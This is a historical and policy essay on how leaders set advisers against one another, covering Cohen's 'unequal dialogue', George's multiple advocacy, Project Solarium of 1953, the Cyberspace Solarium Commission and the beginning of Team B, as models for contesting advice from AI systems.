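# Project Solarium, Team B and red teams as models for contesting AI advice

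## Why leaders set advisers against one another

In structured disagreement, a leader has advisers argue against one another under set rules. Governments have used it mostly in defence, intelligence and foreign policy, where a few leaders make decisions by relying on specialists who know far more than they do. The best-known American examples are Project Solarium (1953), in which the Eisenhower administration gave each of three teams a different Cold War strategy to argue for, and Team B (1976), a group of outsiders who wrote a rival to the official intelligence estimate of the Soviet Union. Many armed forces also keep red teams, which challenge plans or play the adversary. More recently, AI researchers have run experiments in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge.

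All of these respond to the same problem, which is that a leader who cannot redo an expert's analysis has to judge it by other signs, such as the adviser's record, rank or confidence, or whether other experts agree. Those signs have some value, but they are evidence about the adviser more than about the advice. Structured disagreement relies on the possibility that a leader who could never have found the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once another expert points it out. This can fail if the flaw is too technical for the leader to recognise even then, or if a more persuasive speaker wins with a weaker argument.

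### The unequal dialogue

Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, studied how civilian leaders deal with this difficulty in wartime. In *Supreme Command in the 21st Century*, Cohen (2002) found that the best wartime leaders of democracies questioned and badgered their generals but rarely overruled them. They expected blunt disagreement in private and obedience afterwards. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak freely and the civilian decides. He argued against the "normal theory" of civil-military relations, in which politicians set the objectives, provide the resources, pick a commander and intervene only to replace one who fails.

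Cohen thinks the dialogue is necessary partly because so much in war is political, including details that look purely technical. In the Second World War, for example, the decision whether to speed up Atlantic convoys by two knots went to Winston Churchill. Ships in a faster convoy were safer, but slower ships could not join it and ran a greater risk. Britain's survival depended on these shipments, so someone answerable to the public had to choose.

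Senior officers also disagree with one another. In an interview for PBS NewsHour's *Conversation*, Cohen described a dispute inside the Royal Air Force over "Window", a method of deceiving German radar. The officers in charge of bombers wanted to use it to reduce their losses over Germany. Those in charge of air defence feared that the Germans would learn the method and use it over British cities. The experts had no right answer to find, and the decision went to Churchill. Cohen adds that officers who rise in peacetime may be unsuited to war, and that civilians can discover this only through long and intense discussion with them.

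Not everyone accepts Cohen's view. *The Unequal Professional Dialogue* (Connelly, 2010) quotes the political scientist Michael Desch, who wanted to restore the older division of labour, in which civilians defer to officers on tactics and operations, and officers submit completely to civilians on grand strategy and politics. Cohen's evidence does not settle the dispute. The book behind his article studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, all of whom won their wars, so it cannot show how often leaders who questioned their officers just as hard made matters worse.

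The point about disagreeing officers holds despite the objection, because it does not depend on civilians being wise. Feaver and Kohn (2021) recall in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that in 2006 some distinguished officers advised President George W. Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it. Bush therefore could not simply defer to the military and had to decide which officers to believe.

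### What a single recommendation leaves out

Feaver and Kohn, whose article the National Defense University gives senior officers to read, are wary of the phrase "best military advice", which recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have used to describe what they owe the president. To civilians, "best" implies that there is only one, and the phrase can sound like a threat, because if the president rejects the recommendation and it leaks, it becomes the basis for criticism. The phrase reflects a difference in how the two groups approach a crisis, when civilians look for options and want to decide late, while officers tend to want one clearly defined choice early so that they can plan.

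Both habits are reasonable, but voters choose the civilians, who therefore have what Feaver and Kohn call a "right to be wrong". In their view, this includes a right to hear a viable version of the course the president prefers, if only to see how difficult it would be.

Doubts can be lost as advice moves up a hierarchy. Connelly retells how General René Cogny, a French commander in Indochina, began to doubt the operation at Dien Bien Phu, which he had proposed. His staff wrote a hard-hitting analysis, but Cogny sent his superior a more equivocal memorandum that raised some of the problems without seriously challenging the plan. The operation ended in disaster, and the superior had never seen the strongest case against it.

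Whole options can also fail to reach a leader. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, cites an example from I. M. Destler, a specialist in how governments organise foreign policy. Only the US Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. Yet the question of giving them up did not reach the president, because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the bureaucratic consequences of recommending a change. Destler gives a new White House system for ordering policy studies much of the credit for President Richard Nixon's eventual decision to renounce the weapons.

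Shared assumptions are even harder to see, because the people who hold them have no reason to mention them. President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, selected bombing targets in North Vietnam themselves, but according to Cohen they never questioned the assumptions behind the Army's search-and-destroy operations. Connelly similarly traces the military's early difficulties in Iraq more to agreement than to disagreement. Civilian and military leaders had long agreed that the armed forces should not take the lead in nation-building, but in Iraq the armed forces had to do it.

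Asking officials for a list of options does not help much, because they can put the course they want between two "straw men" that nobody would choose. Several writers George cites complained about this trick. Experts also do not reliably correct one another. George cites Victor Thompson, a student of bureaucracy, who observed that experts often tacitly agree not to challenge each other's expertise. A generalist can break this agreement by asking questions that would never occur to a specialist.

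Cohen thinks the leader could be that generalist. His example is Lincoln, who had served for about a month in an Indian campaign and accomplished a lot by asking what the army was trying to do and how. George doubted that the chief decision-maker could fill the role adequately. If George is right, somebody else has to ask the awkward questions, and the leader has to decide who does this and under what rules.

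### Four forms of structured disagreement

In assigned advocacy, each team receives one option and makes the best case for it. Project Solarium is the standard example. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) describes how three task forces analysed positions the president directed them to take up. Competitive analysis starts from evidence instead of options. A second team examines the same material as the official analysts and writes a rival estimate.

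A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the favoured view, whether or not they agree with it. A red team is a group that challenges a plan or estimate, or plays the adversary. (AI companies use the same term for a different activity, testing their models for faults.) The forms differ on five design questions.

| Form | Who chooses the positions? | Who chooses the people? | What evidence do they share? | Do they believe what they argue? | Who judges? |
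|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned advocacy | The leader or the leader's staff | The leader or the leader's staff | Usually the same for every team | Not necessarily | The leader |
| Competitive analysis | Nobody in advance; each team draws its own conclusions | The official who commissions the second team | The same as the official analysts | Yes | Whoever receives both estimates |
| Devil's advocate | The favoured view fixes it; the advocate takes the other side | The leader or the group, often from its own members | The same as the group | Not necessarily | The leader or group that holds the favoured view |
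| Red team | The plan under challenge fixes it, or the adversary's likely aims | The organisation that owns the plan, or its superiors | Varies; a team playing the adversary may see only what the adversary would | Usually when criticising, not when playing the adversary | The commander or organisation that asked for the challenge |

Whoever decides each question can settle the result in advance. The person who writes the list of positions also decides which options the leader will not hear. In competitive analysis nobody assigns positions, but the choice of people can have the same effect, since a team of known sceptics will probably return a sceptical estimate. A dispute is easier to follow when both sides share the same evidence, because any remaining differences must come from assumptions and reasoning.

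Advocates who believe their case know it well and will fight for it, but they may also have careers or departments to protect. Someone assigned to argue an unpopular case takes less personal risk, but listeners can discount the argument because it was assigned. Devil's advocates and red teams often report to the people whose plan they attack, who judge the criticism and can ignore it.

### Multiple advocacy and its conditions

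Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed a theory of when argument among advisers helps a leader. In the arrangement he called multiple advocacy, the leader regulates a contest between departments that already hold different views and interests, whereas the forms in the table require the leader to create the disagreement. George contrasted multiple advocacy with centralised management that discourages or neutralises internal dissent, and with unregulated bureaucratic bargaining, in which the strongest department may win even if it is not the best informed.

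The theory has demanding conditions:

- There must be no serious imbalance among the advocates in competence, information or influence. Influence here covers access to the president and the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and the ability to find allies in Congress or the media.
- The leader must take part, and keep watch over how the debate is working.
- There must be enough time for debate. Roger Hilsman, another student of foreign-policy making, had stipulated in 1959 that circumstances should "make no demand for speed".

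Multiple advocacy requires time for debate, and George acknowledged that a fast-moving crisis is likely to strain it just when a balanced examination of the options matters most.

To meet these conditions, George wanted the executive to make sure that every interesting option had an advocate, to make up for what weaker advocates lacked, and to catch malfunctions in the process before they affected the choice. He identified nine types of malfunction by examining American decisions on commitment, intervention and escalation. The president's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs would run the system as its "custodian". The custodian should not also advise on policy, defend it in public, guard the president's personal power or carry out decisions, because an official who wants one side to win is badly placed to give both a fair hearing.

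Some of the support came from laboratory experiments. In a 1965 study, Joseph Bower simulated 58 committees, each with three Harvard business students deciding on a capital budget. Members had identical preferences over outcomes in some committees but not in others. Conflict helped somewhat in solving the problem, but severe conflict could keep a group from agreeing. Bower tested only groups that decided by unanimity or majority vote. George conjectured that a leader who listened and then decided might keep the benefit and avoid much of the deadlock, but he warned against applying findings from such simple experiments directly to government.

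A lively debate can still be poorly informed. George rated the 1954 American debate over intervening in Indochina as unusually vigorous and effective, but concluded that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for their arguments.

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, a response published alongside George's article, objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid very little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to perform it. George had cited Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant, as someone with a well-defined role, but Destler replied that Cutler's influence seemed to have been far less than a custodian would need. He also doubted that making a good decision would be enough to get it carried out, since much of what governments do stems from things other than senior people's orders.

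Destler also described a human problem, drawing on Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy. A president who chooses between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. Presidents are therefore slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose prestige is at stake, and they give more weight to the person who must carry out the decision than to a bystander, however good the bystander's argument.

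George's rejoinder followed directly in the same issue of the American Political Science Review (1972), but he had already given part of an answer in his original article. There he separated the quality of a decision from its outcome, which later events also shape, and acknowledged that his theory rested on a special class of foreign-policy decisions. He also proposed that a competent analytical staff reporting directly to the executive serve as a check on partisan advocates. That proposal partly answers the complaint about implementation. The complaint about leverage is harder to answer, because analysts cannot make a reluctant cabinet secretary share information unless the president backs them.

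Moens (1988) later found a different weakness in George's model. *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* examined four issues from the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, when the advisory system came close to that model. Moens judged the basic principles sound, but found that the system did not produce multiple options when the advisers held similar views. In that situation the custodian did better to join the argument, which George had advised against. The evidence is limited to four issues under one president, but the result is to be expected, because rules for a fair debate don't create disagreement among advisers who already agree.

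Too much disagreement is also dangerous. *The Polythink Syndrome*, by Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne, describes advisory groups that become paralyzed because each member pushes a different policy. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review George published with Eric Stern thirty years after the original theory, describes presidents as trying to avoid both excessive conformity and destructive conflict.

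### When the adviser is a machine

AI advice to a commander or minister comes from software that gathers large amounts of data, assesses a situation and recommends what to do. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of a system that alerts a combatant commander, one of the most senior US officers, to unusual behaviour by an adversary and suggests ways to deter it. The question of how to contest such advice arises now because these systems are already in use. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for one of them, Maven Smart System. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's use of AI has spread from managing battles to helping senior officials plan for scenarios and develop courses of action.

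Some of George's conditions look easier to meet with machines. A second AI adviser can have the same data and computing power as the first and answer in minutes, and no cabinet officer's pride has to depend on which one the minister believes. The minister still has to take part. As Moens found with human advisers, two AI advisers that approach a problem in the same way do not give the minister a real second option.

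## Assigned advocacy: Project Solarium, 1953

Project Solarium began with a disagreement between President Dwight Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. The Truman administration's policy of containment aimed to stop Soviet expansion without trying to reverse it, and Eisenhower had campaigned against it in 1952 as defeatist. He also inherited a large military budget. The United States spent $45 billion on defence in 1952, 68% of all federal spending, according to *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025), a paper from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

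On 8 May 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles discussed the matter in the White House solarium with a few other officials. Hudson retells the conversation from a history by Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department under Eisenhower, and the historian Richard Immerman. Dulles thought that time was working against the United States. He wanted to draw a firm line that the Soviets could cross only at the risk of general war, and to reverse the gains communism had already made. Eisenhower doubted that time favoured the Soviets, and thought that containment could still work, though not at the price Truman had been paying. He asked for a study of the alternatives rather than overruling Dulles. According to Cutler's memoirs, Dulles sketched the three options, and other officials proposed giving each one to its own team.

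### Setting up the contest

Cutler wrote out the plan the next day in a memorandum that Smith and colleagues reprint. Each team was to prepare its option "in the same spirit that an advocate works up a case" for court. A separate panel of about five people would first draft precise terms of reference. Cutler wanted these to cover everything involved in planning a major campaign, including forces, casualties, money, timetables, relations with allies, and what to do with a territory once it was won. General James Doolittle led the panel at Eisenhower's suggestion.

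The three options were:

- **Task Force A, containment.** Continue to build up the strength of the United States and its allies, and exploit Soviet weaknesses without materially increasing the risk of general war.
- **Task Force B, a line.** Announce a line around the Soviet bloc, and treat any military advance across it as the start of a general war.
- **Task Force C, rollback.** Weaken and disrupt the Soviet bloc by political, economic, military and covert means, and accept greater risks in doing so.

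Eisenhower (1953) attached a plan for the project's practical arrangements to his *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*. The teams would work at the National War College in Washington, whose commandant, Lieutenant General H. A. Craig, ran the project. All the teams would hear the same opening briefings from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA, the State Department and others. The plan suggested a cover story that the group was a board reviewing national security education. Outside experts who came to answer questions would learn only that they were helping with a War College project.

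Cutler had imagined teams of three to five, but each ended up with seven members. George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated containment, led the team that argued for it. Dulles had recently dismissed him from the State Department. Major General James McCormack, an Air Force officer and nuclear weapons expert, led the line team. Admiral Richard Conolly led the rollback team, five of whose seven members were military officers. The teams were due to start work on 5 June and take about six weeks.

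Smith and colleagues write that the teams had instructions to work independently until they first rehearsed their arguments. The May plan was looser and provided for frequent joint sessions to exchange ideas. *United States National Security Policy*, in the State Department's published record, Foreign Relations of the United States, lists notes from a first joint session on 26 June. So the teams probably worked apart for about three weeks and then knew a good deal about each other's cases before they met the president. The plan also had Doolittle's panel criticise the drafts twice, to make sure that the final presentations were "of the type and substance desired", whereas a barrister would not normally have to show a case to the court's officials before presenting it.

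Hudson reports Immerman's finding that the planners had also considered a fourth option, a preventive war that might have begun with an American nuclear strike, and quietly abandoned it early in the process. There was never a Task Force D, as the May plan lists people for three teams and only three presented in July. The line team did discuss preventive war in its report, as the main alternative to its own policy, and rejected it.

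The historian Melvyn Leffler points out that Solarium also had no team assigned to argue for détente, a negotiated easing of the conflict. Stalin had died in March, so the idea was not far-fetched. Kennan's team did say that the United States needed a serious negotiating position and should not appear to be the side that wanted the Cold War to continue, but it did so as part of a case for containment. Nobody spent six weeks working out the best case for a settlement, so the president did not hear one.

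### What the three teams argued

James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, later circulated summaries that members of each team had checked. The comparison below follows his *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (1953).

| | Containment team | Line team | Rollback team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intentions | Hostile and committed to the destruction of Western capitalism, but capable of change and showing signs of it | Set on conquest, but likely to turn defensive when faced with a clear threat of general war | A threat the United States cannot go on living with; the Soviet state will not fall apart by itself |
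| Risk of general war | Not high, and the policy would not raise it | Lower than before, because the Soviets would know what an attack meant | Higher, and worth accepting |
| Cost | About $40 billion a year in the long run, perhaps somewhat more | No lower than present levels, but stable | About $60 billion in each of fiscal years 1954 and 1955, falling below $45 billion by 1958 |

Kennan's team was assigned to defend containment, but it went beyond that assignment by urging the United States to take the offensive by political means, above all in Germany. It proposed to negotiate for a reunified and independent Germany, with foreign troops either leaving or withdrawing into enclaves that could be supplied by sea. It hoped that a Soviet withdrawal from Germany might lead to further withdrawals from Eastern Europe. Kennan recalled in 1988 that the team had felt free to say where it disagreed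 with the policy it was defending.

The line team could not find a short line that would protect only what was essential to American security. Every candidate left out allies, bases or industry that the United States needed, so the team drew the line along the existing borders of the Soviet bloc. Congress would pass a joint resolution to show that the country meant it. If local communists seized power in a country on the American side, the United States would be free to respond as it saw fit. The historian H. W. Brands has complained that the team never made clear where the line ran. Lay's summary is fairly clear about that but less clear about what would count as crossing the line, since the team ruled out "trifling" border incidents and trusted the president and the public to recognise a real attack.

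The team also described its policy as supporting existing policies, and said it could accept many of the other teams' recommendations. This made it an odd choice as one of three alternatives, because a president could adopt both the line and most of containment. Historians who trace the final policy to both teams are describing a combination that the line team itself had proposed.

Conolly's team proposed the sharpest break with existing policy. Its plan had three stages, with detailed tasks for the first five years, the time it thought the Soviet Union would need to become able to deal the United States a destructive blow. The team wanted to outlaw the American Communist Party, help Chinese Nationalist forces retake the island of Hainan, and use atomic weapons in Korea if the fighting there resumed. It expected the allies to oppose the plan, and proposed to reveal it to them in full only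 gradually, as successes came in. It thought that by 1965 the Soviet satellites would be free or disaffected enough to weaken the bloc.

Part of the disagreement between containment and rollback came from the assignments. Kennan's team was told to assume that the free world could use time to its advantage, a point on which Eisenhower and Dulles had differed in May. Conolly's team concluded from its own study that time had been working against the United States. Readers of both reports could learn what follows from each belief. But Kennan's team did not have to test its assumption, and readers could not tell from the reports which belief was right.

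The three teams' views on spending were closer to one another's than to the president's. All of them held that the economy could afford the expense, and that the real limit was how much the country could produce, with bankruptcy a lesser worry. The containment team advised keeping taxes at or above their present level. The line team hoped to save what small wars would otherwise cost, and the rollback team promised savings once the Cold War was won, but no team was assigned to argue for a cheaper defence in the next few years.

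### The presentations and the refusal

Eisenhower set aside all of Thursday 16 July. Cutler noted in a *Memorandum for the Record* that the president wanted to start at 8:30 a.m., give each team two hours, and hold all questions until the end so that questions to one team would not use up another's time. The audience included the vice president, most of the senior cabinet and the Joint Chiefs.

Nobody has found a full record of the discussion. The best evidence is the minutes of the National Security Council (1953) and a memorandum Cutler attached to them. Eisenhower said he had never attended a better staff job, and he thought the similarities between the presentations were more important than the differences. Several of his remarks then counted strongly against rollback. He said the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, because there would be no individual freedom afterward.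 He also asked what the United States would do with Russia if it won, since Americans had been reluctant after earlier wars to occupy conquered territory properly. He said that if a government demanded more of a free people over a long period than they wanted to give, it would need more and more controls, and the country would become a garrison state. He added that the United States had to win its allies' support, since its forward bases were on their territory.

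Participants later remembered the occasion as a triumph. Andrew Goodpaster, a member of the rollback team who became Eisenhower's staff secretary, said in 1980 that the president had spoken without notes for more than half an hour. He credited Kennan with saying that Eisenhower had shown his "intellectual ascendancy" over everyone in the room, and Kennan did not object when Goodpaster repeated this in front of him in 1988. Both men admired the president and were recalling the event more than 25 years later. Cutler's memorandum confirms that Eisenhower summed up with some force, but it also records a less flattering aftermath.

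Eisenhower asked the teams to hold a mass meeting, agree on the best features of the three presentations and combine them into a unified policy. After he left, they told Cutler that they could not. The containment and rollback teams disagreed most strongly. The members were tired and some had other commitments, but Cutler wrote that they also differed about what the Russians intended, and that those differences could be "compromised into a watered-down position but not really agreed to". When Cutler reported this, Eisenhower "seemed very put out" and left him to work out what to do.

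The refusal should not have been very surprising, because the administration had asked 21 people to build the strongest case they could for incompatible views of the Soviet Union, and after six weeks they believed, or were at least committed to, what they had written. Advocates can show a leader the best case for an option, but they are poorly suited to giving up parts of it, so a leader who wants a compromise needs somebody else to write it.

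Better evidence might have narrowed the disagreement, but little was available. Hudson describes a study by Michael Gallagher that found the intelligence behind Solarium incomplete and inconclusive, as even the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, admitted. The intelligence specialists on each team filled in what was missing with their own speculation. Because all three teams received the same briefings, none could win by knowing something the others did not, but they also had the same gaps in their knowledge. Kennan's team asked what kind of government would follow if the United States destroyed the Soviet state, and thought it wiser to wait for the system to change. Conolly's team thought it would never change enough. Nobody in Washington could have settled that question in the summer of 1953, but the debate could still help Eisenhower by showing him that his choice depended on the answer.

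### From three reports to NSC 162/2

Cutler and the Council's officials were responsible for merging the three reports. The Council's staff summarized them and had team members check the result, and the Council took up the summaries on 30 July. The Planning Board, a group of officials from the main departments overseen by Cutler, then produced a draft called NSC 162. Foreign Relations of the United States lists Council discussions of basic policy on 7, 13 and 29 October. The final version, NSC 162/2, followed. This top-secret directive set out the administration's basic national security policy and became the foundation of what was later called the New Look, a strategy that relied more on nuclear weapons than on conventional forces because they were cheaper.

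William Pickett, the historian whose request led to the release of the Solarium reports in 1985, tried to work out what came from whom. He used a paper of 30 July called the "Proposed New Basic Concept", which contained five recommendations. Pickett traced three of them to the containment team:

- a strong retaliatory force, with a base for mobilisation and defences for North America;
- strong and independent friendly nations, centred on Germany and Japan;
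- foreign aid confined mainly to regional alliances in Western Europe and the Far East.

The fourth was to make public which areas the Soviets could not enter without starting a general war, and he traced it to the line team. He credited the rollback team with the fifth, which called for "aggressive actions of a limited scope" against Soviet-dominated areas within the free world.

Some of these matches are loose. All three teams wanted a strong retaliatory force, and the line team's whole policy depended on one. The part credited to the rollback team is a small remnant of its proposal, covering communist footholds inside the free world but not Eastern Europe. Others divide the credit differently. Kennan wrote in his memoirs that the president had approved his team's concept, and he enjoyed the fact that Dulles now had to carry out the policy of a man he had dismissed. Glenn Snyder, who wrote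 the first scholarly account in 1962, saw the policy as containment with a slight move towards the line team's position. H. W. Brands and Campbell Craig both consider the line team the most important, because it dealt with how to use the threat of nuclear war. The safest reading is that the policy kept containment as its aim, took much of its method from the line team's threat of general war, and gave up rollback as a general strategy.

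The policy's emphasis on limiting cost came from Eisenhower, not from any of the three teams. NSC 162/2 called for enough strength to deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost", and described the basic problem as meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the economy or undermining American values and institutions. Eisenhower was preoccupied with that balance, and his officials were still arguing over it in October.

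The record of the National Security Council (1953) for 7 October shows that the draft was still in dispute. Cutler had reduced the disagreements to pairs of paragraphs. One side held that the threat was Soviet hostility and military power, and that the United States had to pay whatever security cost. The other side, which included the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget, saw a second threat in the damage that permanent high spending would do to the economy and the American way of life. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, asked who was on which side. Eisenhower said he would rather not know, because the Council would work better if that were not an issue. This was a sensible answer to the problem Destler later described, that a president who chooses between pieces of advice also chooses between advisers. In July, by contrast, everyone had known who was arguing for which policy.

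The discussion wandered, and Cutler complained that the Council was turning into a debating society. Dulles objected that nobody had shown the Council precise estimates of the cost of defending the free world, and that without them it could not make an informed decision to put a balanced budget first. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, agreed that they lacked the facts they needed about both the Soviet threat and the economic one. Eisenhower was inclined to side with Humphrey. He thought that Americans would make large sacrifices for a year or two, but that a government that demanded them indefinitely would have to compel people to make them.

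Herbert Brownell, the attorney general, then suggested that the Council stop trying to reconcile the two statements and that the president have both in front of him when he decided on particular programmes. This was close to the logic of Solarium itself, but Cutler rejected it because the departments needed one agreed text to guide them. Eisenhower then pointed to a sentence deep in the draft that mentioned both dangers and asked whether everyone accepted it. They did, so it was moved to the front, and it remains in the final directive as the statement of the basic problem.

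Cutler's objection to Brownell shows a difficulty with any contest of this kind. A leader may benefit from hearing incompatible options separately, but the people who carry out the decision need a single instruction, and writing it is likely to blur the differences between the options that made the debate useful. Smith and colleagues praise the method because it helps keep the final strategy from becoming a diluted mixture. In 1953 the teams themselves warned of a watered-down position, but the officials who came after them had to combine the options anyway.

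### Informing the leader or winning over the officials

Solarium's admirers make two different claims for it. One is that the contest informed Eisenhower, so he made a better choice. The other is that he already knew roughly what he wanted and used the contest to build support among people who disagreed. Both are respectable reasons to hold a debate, but a debate meant to inform a leader must be able to change the leader's mind, so the options the leader dislikes need advocates as good as the others. A debate meant to build support can have a foregone conclusion, and it succeeds if the losing officials feel they were heard and then carry out the policy.

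Gallagher makes the best-known case for the first claim. He argues that Solarium produced "productive dissent", in which the teams laid out their assumptions and analysis for everyone to see, and that its advantage was that it slowed the decision down. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that the method forces each team to produce a coherent plan with its costs and risks, and lets people dissent without seeming disloyal, because dissent is their job. But they also count speed among its strengths, and put the time from start to presidential decision at just over six weeks. Gallagher's description fits the record better. No decision came on 16 July, and the directive took until the end of October, more than five months after the conversation in the solarium.

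Kennan's and Conolly's reports support part of this case. They set out in unusual detail what each policy would require, including yearly spending and the treatment of individual countries, and Eisenhower's remarks about garrison states and the aftermath of victory addressed real differences between the policies. But the October meeting counts against the idea that Solarium had clarified the trade-off that mattered most to him. At that meeting, three months after the presentations, the secretaries of state and the Treasury both said they lacked the figures to weigh defence against the economy. Solarium had compared three ways of confronting the Soviet Union but not different levels of spending.

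Immerman argued the second claim most bluntly, writing that Eisenhower "stacked the deck". He pointed to the choice of Kennan to lead the containment team instead of Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, which set out the Truman administration's more militarised and expensive version of containment. He also pointed to the disappearance of preventive war as an option and to Goodpaster's place on the rollback team. Goodpaster said in 1982 that Eisenhower had put him there to moderate its recommendations.

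Hudson calls Immerman's evidence circumstantial, and the planning papers support that description. The list that Eisenhower sent to the State Department in May already had Kennan as chairman of his team, but it also had Nitze as a member, and Nitze was gone by July. The proposed chairmen of the other two teams did not end up leading them either, and Cutler had warned that some of the people chosen might be unable to serve, so the differences between the list and the final teams are weak evidence of a plan. Goodpaster's testimony is stronger because he was there, although he gave it almost thirty years later. If he was right, the team arguing for rollback, the option the president liked least, included a member whose role was to soften it, and the president did not hear the strongest case for rollback.

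Bowie remembered the purpose in much the same way. He said Eisenhower wanted the officials to hear the arguments from experts, and then to hear the president say "This is the way it's going to be". Goodpaster thought Solarium had given the administration a "single controlling idea", so the president no longer needed to influence every decision. More recently, Hal Brands (a different historian from H. W. Brands) has written that Eisenhower "knew, basically, what he wanted", and that the exercise served to stress-test the policies that would guide the country in a long Cold War. This is a middle position, in which a leader may be fairly sure of a policy and still want to find its weaknesses.

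The second claim explains the record better, at least on the broad direction of policy. Eisenhower disagreed with Dulles about time on 8 May, spoke against the risks of rollback on 16 July, and ended up in October with a version of containment. The accounts of those months don't show him changing his mind on any large question. His annoyance in July also supports this claim. He had just received three clear alternatives, and if he had mainly wanted those, he would have had no reason to mind that they stayed separate. His annoyance makes more sense if he wanted his officials to unite behind a policy.

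Solarium only partly succeeded in building support. Rollback stopped being a serious option for general policy, although Dulles had argued for much of it in May and the 1952 campaign had promised it. This bears on Destler's worry about whether officials will carry out a decision they did not want. But by October the exercise had not narrowed the disagreement between the military chiefs and the Treasury over spending, as one would expect, since no team had argued the matter in front of them.

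The political scientist Ionut Popescu judges Solarium by the results of the policy it produced and finds it wanting, because defence costs kept rising, which Eisenhower had tried to prevent. Popescu thinks Eisenhower relied too much on his ability to predict how growth, deficits and military spending would affect one another over many years, and would have done better to adjust the strategy as he went along. H. W. Brands adds that the Soviets soon accelerated their own nuclear programme, and that Eisenhower let American policy drift in response. Craig notes that a new paper of August 1954, less than a year after NSC 162/2, already had to allow for a large Soviet nuclear force later in the decade.

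George argued about decisions generally that bad results do not prove a bad process, since later events also affect the outcome. Hudson objects to Popescu's criticism on the grounds that many historians value Solarium for its process, or for the general framework it gave the administration, and not as a fixed plan. The objection is fair, but it makes the exercise hard to fault. If rising costs do not count against Solarium, the collapse of the Soviet Union almost four decades later, which admirers often mention, cannot count in its favor. Popescu's criticism at least concerns something the exercise could have addressed. A fourth team told to defend the country on a smaller budget would have had to say what it would give up, and Eisenhower could have put its answer to the other three teams.

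### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Most of the documents stayed secret for three decades, and Solarium became famous only after their release. In 2008 Michèle Flournoy and Shawn Brimley, two defence policy specialists, called for a new Project Solarium, and others have repeated the call since. No president is known to have held one. Congress created the most ambitious imitation, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, through the defence authorisation act for 2019.

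The bipartisan commission had three teams, as in 1953. One explored deterrence, another explored how to build international norms for behaviour online, and the third explored persistent engagement, a strategy of continually confronting adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting for attacks. The commission then combined their work into an approach it called "layered deterrence" and sent Congress more than 75 recommendations.

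One critic, whom Hudson quotes, observed that the first Solarium reported to a president with deep experience of strategy, while the second reported to a divided Congress whose members varied widely in expertise. Eisenhower could hear three incompatible cases, reject most of one and accept the consequences. The commission reproduced the three teams of 1953 but had no single official to hear them and then decide. A commission that needs votes from both parties has every reason to keep something from each team, and a legislature can take up some recommendations and ignore others without choosing between the strategies behind them.

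## A rival estimate from outsiders: Team B, 1976

Project Solarium compared policies, while Team B dealt with a prior question, what Soviet nuclear forces could do and what Soviet leaders wanted them for. American intelligence agencies gave their joint written judgment on this every year in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), issued by the Director of Central Intelligence. The estimate, numbered NIE 11-3/8, covered Soviet forces for intercontinental war. Senator Gary Hart later pointed out that it could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending and the chances of an arms control agreement.

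Soviet forces had grown greatly since the mid-1960s, and officials disagreed about whether Moscow wanted to match the United States or overtake it. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its published documents on the period, U.S. intelligence agencies judged in 1974 that the Soviets probably wanted at least equality, plus "some degree of strategic advantage" if they could get it. Critics thought this understated Soviet aims. The debate was also politically awkward for President Gerald Ford, because Ronald Reagan was about to challenge him for the Republican nomination and accuse his administration of letting the country fall behind the Soviet Union.

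### The advisory board's complaint

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of prominent people from outside the agencies who reviewed intelligence for the president. In 1975 its members included the physicist Edward Teller and the inventor Edwin Land. On 8 August its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed Ford a letter in which he called the 1974 estimate "seriously misleading" and complained of a complacency that the facts did not support (*Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, 1975).

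Anderson's examples were technical. Nobody had conclusive data on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the evidence could support either the best or the worst case, but the agencies had averaged the two. They had assumed that American missile submarines would stay safe from attack until 1985, although the Soviets were working on detection methods that the United States did not fully understand. They had also judged it unlikely that Soviet air defences would be able to stop low-flying bombers within ten years, though Soviet training had changed noticeably around 1972. The board thought that in each case experts had filled a gap in the evidence with a judgment, which readers had then come to treat almost as a fact.

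The board's first suggestion was to have separate teams produce "competitive analyses" of the most important questions. Its second, less noticed suggestion was that officials ask the agencies to make their best case that the country faced a serious problem and their best case that it did not. That would have been assigned advocacy for both sides, but in the experiment that followed, nobody had the job of making the reassuring case.

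Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State and national security adviser, was lukewarm. On the morning of the meeting he told Ford that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", but that the estimates could be improved. The source notes to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* record the remark.

### From Colby's resistance to Bush's consent

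William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, did not want a rival team. He proposed, with the unanimous support of the heads of the intelligence agencies, that the board first look at the 1975 estimate, which was already under way. He explained that he had not received Anderson's letter until 9 September and by then could not spare the analysts to answer it in detail. In December he wrote to Anderson that the letter's statements were so sweeping that they needed a specific reply, and that he was worried about the impression they had left on the president.

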